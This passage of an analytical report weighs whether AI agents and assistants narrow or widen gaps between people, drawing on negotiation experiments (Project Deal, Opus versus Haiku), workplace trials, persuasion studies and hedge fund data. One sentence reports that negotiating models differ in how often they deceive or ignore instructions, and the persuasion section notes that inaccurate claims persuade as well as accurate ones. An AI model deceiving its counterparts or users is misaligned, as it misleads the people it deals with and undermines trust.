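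The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Share of the mean price ($20.05) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 13.4% | 0.030 |
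| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 12.2% | 0.015 |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | | 0.378 |

The average participant took part in about 5.7 deals per market, counting purchases and sales, so two extra deals is a big difference. But both sides can gain from an extra deal. The price gaps are better evidence on step 2, because every dollar an Opus user gained on price came from a colleague.

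Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other. Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item, or 18 percent of the mean price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

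These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having. It has published its data and methods, which makes the result easier to check.

If both sides of a deal moved from Haiku to Opus, the estimated price would rise by only 23 cents, because the gains to buyers and sellers almost cancel. The Tullock model similarly predicts that matched upgrades leave the odds unchanged.

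### Whether the losing side noticed

After the agents had finished, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

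Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The ratings fit this conclusion, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Preferring the Haiku results was not necessarily a mistake, since someone might reasonably care more about getting a book they wanted than about paying $2 too much for it.

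Still, participants could compare all four sets of results, whereas real customers see only one price and have to guess what a better agent would have paid.

A seller would need to sell about fifty items through both models to have a good chance of detecting a price gap of $3.64, judging by how much the gaps varied across the 44 items. A landlord with four hundred leases could run such a test and then buy whichever agent did better, but a tenant who signs a lease every few years makes too few deals to do the same. This gives the landlord another of the advantages that Galanter attributed to repeat players.

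In the earlier $10 million dispute, the weaker company matched its rival's upgrade, but to do so it had to know that its agent was costing it money. If people cannot tell when this is happening, a gap in agent quality could last much longer than one would expect from the price of a better agent.

### What a weaker agent costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested much wider differences in ability than the one between Opus and Haiku, which came from the same company and generation. It simulated sales of 50 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each of nine models negotiated with itself and with the others, as both buyer and seller. Both agents were told the retail price, but only the seller was told the wholesale cost and only the buyer was told its budget. The buyer made the first offer, and the negotiation failed if the agents had not agreed after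 30 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of having a weaker agent by comparing DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They looked only at the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more than buyers whose agent matched the seller's, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 percent less.

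When a weak agent sells for a lower price, the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does, because the seller paid the same amount for the goods. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $20,000 and a strong agent could sell it for $24,000. If a weak agent sells it for 14 percent less, the dealer gets $20,640, and the profit falls 84 percent, from $4,000 to $640.

These percentages come mostly from expensive properties, since the average payment was more than $1.4 million. Even on a $300,000 home, a 2 percent gap could matter to a buyer, because it amounts to $6,000.

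The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's across all the pairings. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. If real markets work this way, better agents would help shops and landlords more than their customers. But in Project Deal, the gains to buyers and sellers were about equal.

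Liang and Xu (2026) show more clearly what happens when either side upgrades its model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 simulated supply-chain negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. In one part of the study, they paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the two sides' combined profit.

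| | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| Seller uses GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Upgrading helped whichever side did it, but the size of the gain depended on the opponent's strength. A buyer gained 10.4 percentage points by upgrading against a weak seller and 2.7 points against a strong one. A seller gained 6.7 points against a weak buyer and 14.4 points against a strong one. If both sides upgraded, the seller ended up 4 points better off, so matched upgrades offset each other less fully than in Project Deal.

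The seller with the stronger model seems to have earned more by holding out longer. When the seller had GPT-5.2 and the buyer had GPT-5-mini, they bargained for 2.46 rounds on average and the seller made $931. When the models were swapped, they bargained for 2.03 rounds and the seller made $680.

### Agents that overspend

A weak agent can also harm its user in ways unrelated to its opponent's skill. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents never to exceed their user's budget. The smallest Qwen model they tested in these pairings exceeded it in 11.8 percent of cases, and GPT-3.5 did in 6.3 percent. As sellers, the same two models sold goods below cost most often.

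People with little money are the most exposed to overspending by agents. Agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, because there was little reason to overspend when the user could afford that price. An agent that spends $900 when a tenant has only $700 could leave her unable to pay her rent.

People with larger budgets had a different problem. Some agents revealed the budget when the seller asked, and the seller then quoted a price close to it. If a phone cost $1,000 in the shops and the user had allowed $1,200, the agent might pay more than $1,000. Agents with larger budgets also settled sooner, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Richer users would lose money as a result, though they could avoid some of the loss by telling the agent they had less to spend.

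OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it exceeded the budget it was given in 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini did far worse in the supply-chain experiments. Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but when GPT-4o-mini negotiated with itself, one side accepted such a contract in 36.2 percent of cases. Keeping to a budget requires comparing two numbers, whereas a buyer in the supply chain had to estimate its earnings under uncertain demand. An agent that handles simple purchases safely may therefore be a poor choice for a complicated contract.

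These errors became rare as models improved. The weakest third of the models in the supply-chain study agreed to loss-making contracts 19.2 percent of the time, the middle third 0.6 percent, and the flagships never. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two older models that do not reason through a problem before answering. Liang and Xu also recommend a separate, inexpensive program that checks whether each contract is profitable.

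This is encouraging for the equalising hypothesis. A cheap but competent agent, such as the guaranteed baseline agents described above, could avoid most of the costly mistakes. It would not remove the price gap, because GPT-5-mini lost money to GPT-5.2 even though both models understood the task.

### Skill at giving instructions

Two people with the same model can get different results if one is better at instructing it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiating the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could get a similar car for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked. They earned bonuses according to how much of the $4,000 their agents won, so they all had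 the same goal.

Even when everyone delegated to the same software, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Differences between participants, including gender and personality, explained about 16.9 percent of the variation. The wording of their instructions, which the researchers converted into numbers for the analysis, explained 63 percent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's goals "machine fluency", and they suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

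Anthropic found much less sign of this in Project Deal. Some participants had asked their agents to bargain hard, and one wanted his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their items also sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had set asking prices about $26 higher, and the $6 difference shrank to about $1 once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either.

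Anthropic's data cannot really establish its claim that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies that the true effect could plausibly range from paying about $3 less to paying about $4 more, and a saving of $3 would be larger than the benefit of having Opus. Also, the adjustment for asking prices is correct only if aggressive sellers asked more because they owned more valuable things. If they asked more for similar things, the adjustment removes part of the effect of their aggression.

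The two experiments can also both be right, because they tested different things. Instructions can differ in many ways besides aggression, and telling an agent to be ruthless may be bad advice. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose instructions participants had written, including negotiations between a landlord and a tenant over a rental contract. According to MIT Sloan, warmth helped the agents reach deals.

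Participants in Project Deal also got more help. Claude interviewed them, and Anthropic used their answers to write each agent's instructions, so participants didn't need to know how to write good instructions themselves. They all worked for an AI company, and probably differed less in machine fluency than the general public does.

If an interview can make up for poor instructions, inequality caused by differences in instructions should be easier to reduce than inequality caused by differences in models. Good instructions are also easy to copy. A tenants' union could pay one skilled person to write them and share them with every member, just as a landlord can reuse instructions across four hundred leases.

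### When flagship models from different companies meet

Jiaxin Pei, who worked on the consumer experiments with Zhu, summarizes their main result in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*: "Stronger agents can exploit weaker ones to get a better deal". Liang and Xu accept this for models from the same company, but argue that when the models come from different companies, a more capable agent does not reliably get more for its user.

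Liang and Xu paired the flagship models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as both buyer and seller. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit, including when each model faced itself. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from the other results they report.

| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer uses Qwen3-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
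| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was by far the worst seller, keeping only 21 percent of the profit against Gemini-3-Pro. But as a buyer it got the highest share against every seller. A company that used a general ranking to choose one model for both purchasing and sales could therefore do well in one and badly in the other.

Liang and Xu found that Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the profit for itself, while GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits and covering costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max usually added a modest margin to its costs and made little effort to get more. The differences between companies largely remained when agents exchanged only numbers, so they do not come mainly from one model being more persuasive than another.

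These results are a useful correction to Project Deal, which tested only Anthropic's models. But all three models in the table were flagships, and neither side in this part of the study had a clearly stronger model, which limits how much the results count against step 2. They show that general ability does not reliably predict bargaining performance among top models, but they do not show that a much weaker model from one company could beat a much stronger one from another.

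Having the best bargainer may matter more to the owners of AI systems than having the best model overall. A developer could try to train a model specifically to bargain, but a large customer could also test several models and choose the best for each job. The customer would then have the advantage without owning any part of a developer.

### Fair splits, patience and private information

One reason the stronger agents did not win by more may be that current models tend to divide things fairly evenly. Liang and Xu compared their results with economic theory's predictions for perfectly rational bargainers. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, the buyer's predicted share of the profit was about 13 percent, but AI buyers got 40.2 percent. When only the buyer was patient, the predicted share was about 91 percent, but AI buyers got 70.9 percent. With all nine models, the results differed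 from the predictions in the direction of an even split.

Training is a possible cause, because developers reward models for being helpful and agreeable. Liang and Xu doubt that this could explain who wins, since similar training should push every company's models in the same direction, yet Qwen's results favoured buyers and OpenAI's favoured sellers. Such training could still explain why all the models avoid extreme results. Their experiments cannot identify the cause.

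If training produces this restraint, whoever controls a model could presumably remove it. A developer might sell customers an agent that looks for fair compromises and use a much tougher one in its own negotiations. The experiments do not test this possibility, but it is a reason not to treat today's moderate gaps as the most a stronger agent could take.

The bargaining rules also affect how much a better model can achieve. Project Deal was an open market in which an agent could look for other buyers, as Opus did with the ruby. In the supply-chain experiments, two agents could deal only with each other, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Each round of delay also reduced a deal's value, by an amount Liang and Xu set separately for each side.

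Patience had a much larger effect than the choice of model. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when they were the patient side and about 26 percent when the seller was. Switching which side had the stronger model changed the buyer's share by only 17 percentage points. But in negotiations between identical models, all the factors that Liang and Xu varied, including patience, together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in how agents split the profit.

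A landlord with several thousand apartments can usually wait another month to fill one, while a tenant may need a home by Friday. Equally good agents would not change that. The tenant could tell her agent to bargain as if she had plenty of time, and Liang and Xu treat patience as a setting that users can choose in this way. But in their experiments, each agent had access to the other's setting and treated it as true. A real landlord might not believe her, especially if the landlord's agent had the end date of her current lease.

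Private information is a less complete explanation for why sellers gained more from better models. In the consumer experiments, only the seller knew what the goods had cost, which might be why the seller's model mattered so much. But in the supply-chain experiments, only the buyer knew the level of demand, and upgrading the seller's model still made more difference on average than upgrading the buyer's. Private information probably matters most when a weak agent reveals it, as the buyer agents did with their budgets.

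### Small sums and friendly colleagues

Items in Project Deal sold for an average of $20.05, and the participants were coworkers who had volunteered. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Nobody supervised the agents during the experiment, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive and that agents working for companies may face very different incentives. The gap between stronger and weaker agents could be larger when both sides are trying hard to win, or smaller if people supervise their agents more closely when a lot of money is at stake.

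The other experiments involved larger imaginary sums, but no agent's user could lose a house or a business. In the used-car study, agents that always split the $4,000 evenly earned their author a bonus of only $2. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) argues that earlier research mostly used narrow settings, such as a structured exchange between two agents, whereas real markets contain many agents that search, communicate and trade in unpredictable ways. Project Deal was the closest of the experiments to a real market, but also the smallest.

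Developers have since released stronger models than any of these, but more recent tests suggest that the gaps remain. *PieArena* (2026) concludes that frontier agents can negotiate about as well as MBA students, but that models still differ in how often they deceive, miscalculate or ignore instructions. *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) compared leading proprietary and open-weight models on more than 110 buying and selling tasks and also found substantial differences in performance.

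None of the experiments compares a developer's unreleased model with the best one the public can use. Anyone could pay for Opus instead of Haiku, so Project Deal shows what a customer might lose by choosing the smaller model. It provides little evidence of what people would lose if a few owners kept the best model for themselves. The wide gaps in the consumer experiments are no better a guide, because DeepSeek-R1 came out about two years after GPT-3.5, and open-weight models currently lag by much less than that.

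The experiments also concern prices, on which two agents can compromise. A court often has to decide for one side or the other, and the agent would have to persuade a human judge, so a 13 percent price advantage cannot be used to estimate the chance of winning a lawsuit.

Nobody has tested whether gains from better agents compound either, as step 3 requires. In Project Deal, each agent started every market with the same $100, so traders could not use earlier gains to buy a better model or more goods. Suppose a trader's Opus agent bought items for $17.60 each, $2.45 below the mean price, and resold them for $22.73, $2.68 above it. The trader would gain 29 percent on each item and, by reinvesting everything, would turn $100 into about $1,290 after ten rounds. That could happen only if the agent kept finding people with weaker agents who were willing to trade at those prices. An experiment that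 let winners keep their money and losers change agents could show how long people would keep accepting such trades.

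## Experiments on whether AI assistance narrows or widens gaps between people

The bargaining agents worked alone once they had their instructions. In other studies, researchers compare people who do a task with an AI assistant to people who do it without one. These studies test the equalising hypothesis more directly, because they show whether the people who were worst at a task gain the most from help with it.

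### Early studies in which weaker workers gained most

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, report a trial from early 2023 in which 453 professionals each completed two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half learned to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time on the second task than the others, and graders who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated the group's work 18 percent higher.

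The correlation between scores on the first and second tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among people with it. With ChatGPT, people who had scored badly on the first task gained one or two points on a seven-point scale, while people who had scored well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

The grades became more equal largely because people let ChatGPT do the writing, so their own skill no longer had much effect. A third of those with access said they had handed in its first answer unedited, and most of the others made only superficial changes. Their work scored no better on average than raw ChatGPT output. Noy and Zhang caution that the tasks suited ChatGPT, since they called for fairly generic writing and no knowledge of a particular company or customer.

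In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff at a large software company. The company gave them a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats. Because it did this in stages, the researchers could compare staff who had the tool with staff who were still waiting for it. This comparison is less reliable than random assignment because managers may have had reasons for choosing who got the tool first.

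Staff with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced resolved 30 percent more. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled staff became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Weaker staff also began to write more like the best staff. They kept some of their gains when the tool broke down, so they seem to have learned something, unlike the writers in Noy and Zhang's trial.

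*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service in which an AI tool also narrowed the gap between staff, but partly by making the best staff worse. Customer ratings improved most for weaker staff, while staff in the top fifth got lower ratings than they would have without the tool, and more of their customers had to contact the company again.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs

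Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food outlets and poultry farms. A random half got a GPT-4 business assistant on WhatsApp. The rest got a standard business guide, which hardly any of them seem to have used.

Over the next two months, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15 percent, while the others lost about 8 percent. The evidence for the loss (p = 0.007) is stronger than for the gain (p = 0.07). The version published in the journal Management Science, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and only a possible gain for the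 stronger owners.

In an early draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. They later dropped this explanation because weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice. A computer model could not use the owners' messages to distinguish the two groups any better than chance.

Weaker and stronger owners followed different suggestions. About 51 percent of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned cutting prices or spending money on advertising, compared with 39 percent of weaker owners without it. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 loses half its profit per sale if it cuts the price by 10 percent, so it must sell twice as many to earn the same profit. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their own business. One rented out gaming accessories in his cybercafé,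 and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

This may explain why the results differ from the earlier ones. A support worker who copies a good reply gets most of the benefit, but an owner in Kenya received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to decide which to try. Suppose an owner tries three suggestions, and each good one raises profit by 5 percent while each bad one lowers it by 5 percent. If a third of the suggestions are good, an owner who chooses at random can expect to lose 5 percent, while one who picks a good suggestion 80 percent of the time can expect to gain 9 percent.

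In this example, better AI would help the owner with poor judgement most. If 90 percent of the suggestions were good, an owner who chose at random would gain 12 percent and one with perfect judgement would gain 15 percent. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a trial with a current model might find a smaller gap, or none. But a better model would still lack information about what customers on a particular street want unless the owner provided it.

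The explanation is also less certain than the results, because Otis and colleagues found it by searching messages and survey answers after the trial. The "weaker" owners were those with less profitable businesses, and some of them may have judged the advice well but lacked the money for anything more ambitious than a discount.

### Trials of AI in legal work

Legal work involves both following suggestions and judging them. A lawyer can often use a competent draft with few changes, but has to decide which arguments are worth making.

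*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis. Law students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most.

The time savings were about the same for slow and fast students, which can widen the gap in output. If one student takes five hours to do a task and another takes three, the faster one does 67 percent more work per hour. If both save an hour, the faster one does twice as much. So GPT-4 could make two lawyers' work more equal in quality while increasing the faster one's lead in quantity.

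Later tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to work without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early model that reasons before it answers) or with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130 percent.

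The students' analysis was deeper when they used o1-preview, while using Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) in their work. vLex, which sells Vincent AI, makes a stronger claim in *Ready for Primetime* (2025), that the tool hallucinated less than both o1-preview and the students themselves.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a newer randomised trial with about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised their overall performance by nearly 60 percent. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who had used AI early on also did better after losing access to it. This fits what happened when the customer-support tool broke down. If some of the benefit stays with the user, losing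 access to the best system does less harm.

AI assistance also helps only the people who use it. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting legal issues in a set of facts. Of the students allowed to use AI without training, 26 percent did so. Ten minutes of training raised the figure to 41 percent. Most of the people a free chatbot could help may therefore not use it, although it seems easy to get more of them to do so.

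These results support the idea that AI can narrow the gap between novice and experienced lawyers. They are less informative about tenants without a lawyer, because even a weak law student knows what a defence is and roughly what a court will accept. Much like the weaker Kenyan owners, the client who brought nine legal grounds to an English housing clinic, only one of them still feasible, had plenty of suggestions but could not tell which to follow.

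### Persuading voters and donors

Persuasion is closer to the contests in step 2 than drafting a memo is, because a campaign wins by changing more minds than its opponents do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and then rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

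The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how many points further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points moved by humans | Extra points moved by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

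The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They still beat random members of the public by only 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by more than that. An ordinary person who handed the conversation to an AI would therefore have done better than a world-class debater who did not. AI greatly reduces the value of being a good debater and creates a new gap between people who have AI and people who don't.

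Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage mainly to speed. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. So a campaign that does not care whether its claims are true would have an advantage over one that does, even if both used the same model.

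If AI persuades by producing many relevant claims quickly, a model somewhat behind the frontier might persuade nearly as well, and exclusive access to the best model would be less of an advantage. But the coached debaters did not catch up with the AI. They had spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Customer-support staff seem to have kept some of what AI taught them, but a campaign that wanted the AI's persuasiveness would need the AI itself in the conversation.

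AI's advantage extended to small donations of real money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. If two charities each held 10,000 such conversations, one using AI and the other using canvassers, the one using AI would raise about £1,470 more.

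When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on a new donation was detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore want to reach people shortly before they vote, and the side that could do so most often would benefit.

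Money may matter more here for reaching voters than for running the AI. The AI's side of a typical six-turn conversation would cost about 12 cents at the illustrative token prices used earlier. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation. A tenants' union could easily afford the AI but might struggle to get thousands of voters to talk to it, while a landlords' association could buy advertising or offer people something for their time.

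Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could strengthen those who already have the most resources, but could also help small charities and grassroots groups if it becomes cheap. They add that AI developers might gain power even if every campaign had equal access, because developers can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for. For example, if developers blocked the leading models from generating arguments for a tax on AI companies, the tax's supporters would have to go back to human canvassers.

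None of the experiments had two AI systems argue opposite sides to the same person. In a real campaign, a voter may hear from both, and much of their effect might cancel out. AI's 4.6-point advantage over the debaters is a better guide to what happens when only one side has AI. But a shift on an opinion scale does not necessarily change a vote, and the participants had volunteered to talk and did not know their persuaders. A landlord's chatbot might have less of an advantage over a neighbour whom the voter has trusted for years.

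### When the user no longer does the work

Sharp and colleagues doubt that the gains for weaker workers will continue with autonomous agents, because researchers found those gains among people who used AI as a tool. An agent that handles an entire process needs little human input, so the process may not involve a weaker worker whom the agent could help.

Agents could narrow gaps further than assistants do. The AI in the persuasion experiments needed no help from a skilled human once a conversation had begun, so it would have worked equally well for a champion debater and for someone who had never debated. But the researchers had written its instructions. In the used-car experiment described earlier, participants wrote their own, and their results varied widely. Delegating a task may therefore replace differences in skill at the task with differences in skill at giving instructions.

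The trials also don't test what happens when some people have more agents than others. Each owner in Kenya had one assistant, and a trial like this cannot measure the advantage of a landlord who runs a hundred agents over a tenant who runs one, even if both know exactly what to ask for.

### Levelling skill and levelling outcomes

AI can narrow gaps in skill, meaning the quality or speed of people's work, or gaps in outcomes, meaning their incomes or their chances of getting what they want. Most of the studies of AI assistants measured only people's work. The Kenyan trial measured what people earned in a real market, and the gap in earnings widened.

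When AI assistance narrows skill gaps among employees, the gap between employees and owners can stay the same or widen. If support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour for the same hourly wage, the labour cost of each problem falls by about 13 percent. The company can keep the savings, pass them on to customers or pay its staff more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, so they could not tell which happened. They add that the company might hire more novices because they are now more productive, or look for AI that replaces its staff altogether.

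The people who gain most in these studies may not gain in the job market. If AI made junior lawyers nearly as good as senior ones but firms responded by hiring fewer juniors, the narrower skill gap would not make the two groups more equal in employment. Sharp and colleagues cite research finding that, in industries exposed to AI, hiring for junior roles has fallen while senior employment has held steady or grown. Economy-wide studies have found little change so far.

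In a dispute, outcomes also depend on the strength of the opponent's case. Suppose a tenant's case scores 2 for quality and her landlord's scores 6, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, as in the Tullock model at r = 1 with equal effort. She wins 25 percent of the time. Now both get the same AI assistant, which raises her score to 5 but leaves the landlord's at 6 because the landlord's lawyer is already experienced. Her chance of winning rises to 45 percent, so in this example the assistant narrows the gap in outcomes as well as the gap in skill.

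But if the landlord buys a stronger system that raises his score to 15, her chance falls back to 25 percent, even though her case is two and a half times as good as it was without AI. A trial that gave law students one assistant and graded their memos would measure her improvement but not the landlord's. The trials of AI assistants are therefore good evidence that cheap AI can make people better off than before, but much weaker evidence about relative advantage, which depends on unequal tools and opposed interests.

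## Field data from investment funds, firms and courts

In markets and courts, people choose their own AI tools and face opponents who do the same. An experiment with a single assistant cannot reproduce these conditions. Since 2022, hedge funds that seem to rely on ChatGPT have picked better stocks than other hedge funds. But earlier AI-driven funds lost their lead, and people who sue without a lawyer seem to win no more often now that chatbots can help them.

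### Finding ChatGPT in a fund's trades

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds that invest for rich people and institutions. They rarely explain how they choose investments, but large ones must report their holdings of American shares every quarter. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these reports in *Generative AI and Asset Management* to estimate how much 644 hedge fund companies relied on generative AI between 2016 and 2024.

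Sheng and colleagues used ChatGPT to answer 14 questions about each company's expectations, such as whether it expected its revenue or workforce to grow, from transcripts of the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. Each answer became a score between −1 and 1. They then measured how well ordinary financial information, such as a company's size and profitability, explained which stocks a fund bought and sold in a quarter. The fund's reliance is the improvement in that explanation when ChatGPT's scores are added. If financial information explains 12 percent of the variation in a fund's trades and the scores raise this to 40 percent, the fund's reliance is 0.28. The average was 0.26.

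Sheng and colleagues counted a fund as an adopter if the improvement was too large to be likely due to chance. By this test, about 21 percent of hedge funds had adopted generative AI by the end of 2022 and almost 60 percent by 2024. Their survey of 33 of the funds gave similar figures, 21 percent and 63 percent.

In a conference response that shares the paper's title, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Goyal (2025) believes the central result but criticises the measure. Adding any 14 numbers to such a calculation improves the fit at least slightly, so every fund has some "reliance", even in years before ChatGPT existed. A fund that traded 60 stocks at random would score about 0.24, while one that traded 500 would score about 0.03. The test for adopters allows for this, but the main comparison of returns uses the unadjusted score, which partly reflects how few stocks a fund trades.

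Goyal also points out that the score ignores direction, so a fund that sold whenever ChatGPT's answers were optimistic would look as reliant on it as one that bought. The August 2025 draft of the paper includes a test of direction, in which trades that followed the AI signal returned 2.57 percent a quarter, compared with 0.35 percent for the others. But Sheng and colleagues worked out each fund's signal from the pattern of its own trades, so a fund that consistently did the opposite of what ChatGPT's answers implied would still count as following the signal.

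### What the 2 to 4 percent compares

Sheng and colleagues estimated the effect on returns with a difference-in-differences comparison, which measures how much the gap between two groups changes after an event. If high-reliance funds earned 1 percentage point a year less than low-reliance funds before ChatGPT and 2 points more than them afterwards, the estimated effect is 3 points. This method removes any constant difference between the groups, such as one always having better analysts.

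The event was the release of ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2022, and the "after" period began that July. From then on, a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance earned abnormal returns 0.45 to 0.87 percentage points a quarter higher than one at the 25th percentile, or about 2 to 4 percent a year, depending on the risk adjustment. The paper has since appeared in the Review of Financial Studies with the same headline figure, according to Ivy College of Business' *Generative AI and Asset Management*.

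This figure compares heavier with lighter apparent users, not users with non-users. It also covers only the shares that funds reported holding at the end of each quarter. Clients may have gained less, because the figure leaves out fees, bets against stocks and anything a fund bought and sold between those dates.

A hedge fund can also beat other hedge funds and still return less than the cheap index funds ordinary savers can buy. By Goyal's figures, hedge funds that bet both on and against stocks returned 11 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 24 and 23 percent in those years. These hedge funds take less market risk, so they should lag in good years.

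Investment companies that don't run hedge funds, such as mutual fund managers, had mixed results. One risk-adjusted measure provides weak evidence that AI helped them, but their unadjusted returns fell as they relied on it more. Sheng and colleagues suggest that hedge funds have better data and more freedom to experiment. Skilled staff seem to matter too. The same increase in reliance came with a gain of 1.32 percentage points a quarter at hedge funds that had advertised AI jobs before ChatGPT, and 0.25 points at other hedge funds. All of them could buy ChatGPT, so the advantage came from the resources they could combine with it, such as data and skilled staff.

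### Smaller and younger hedge funds

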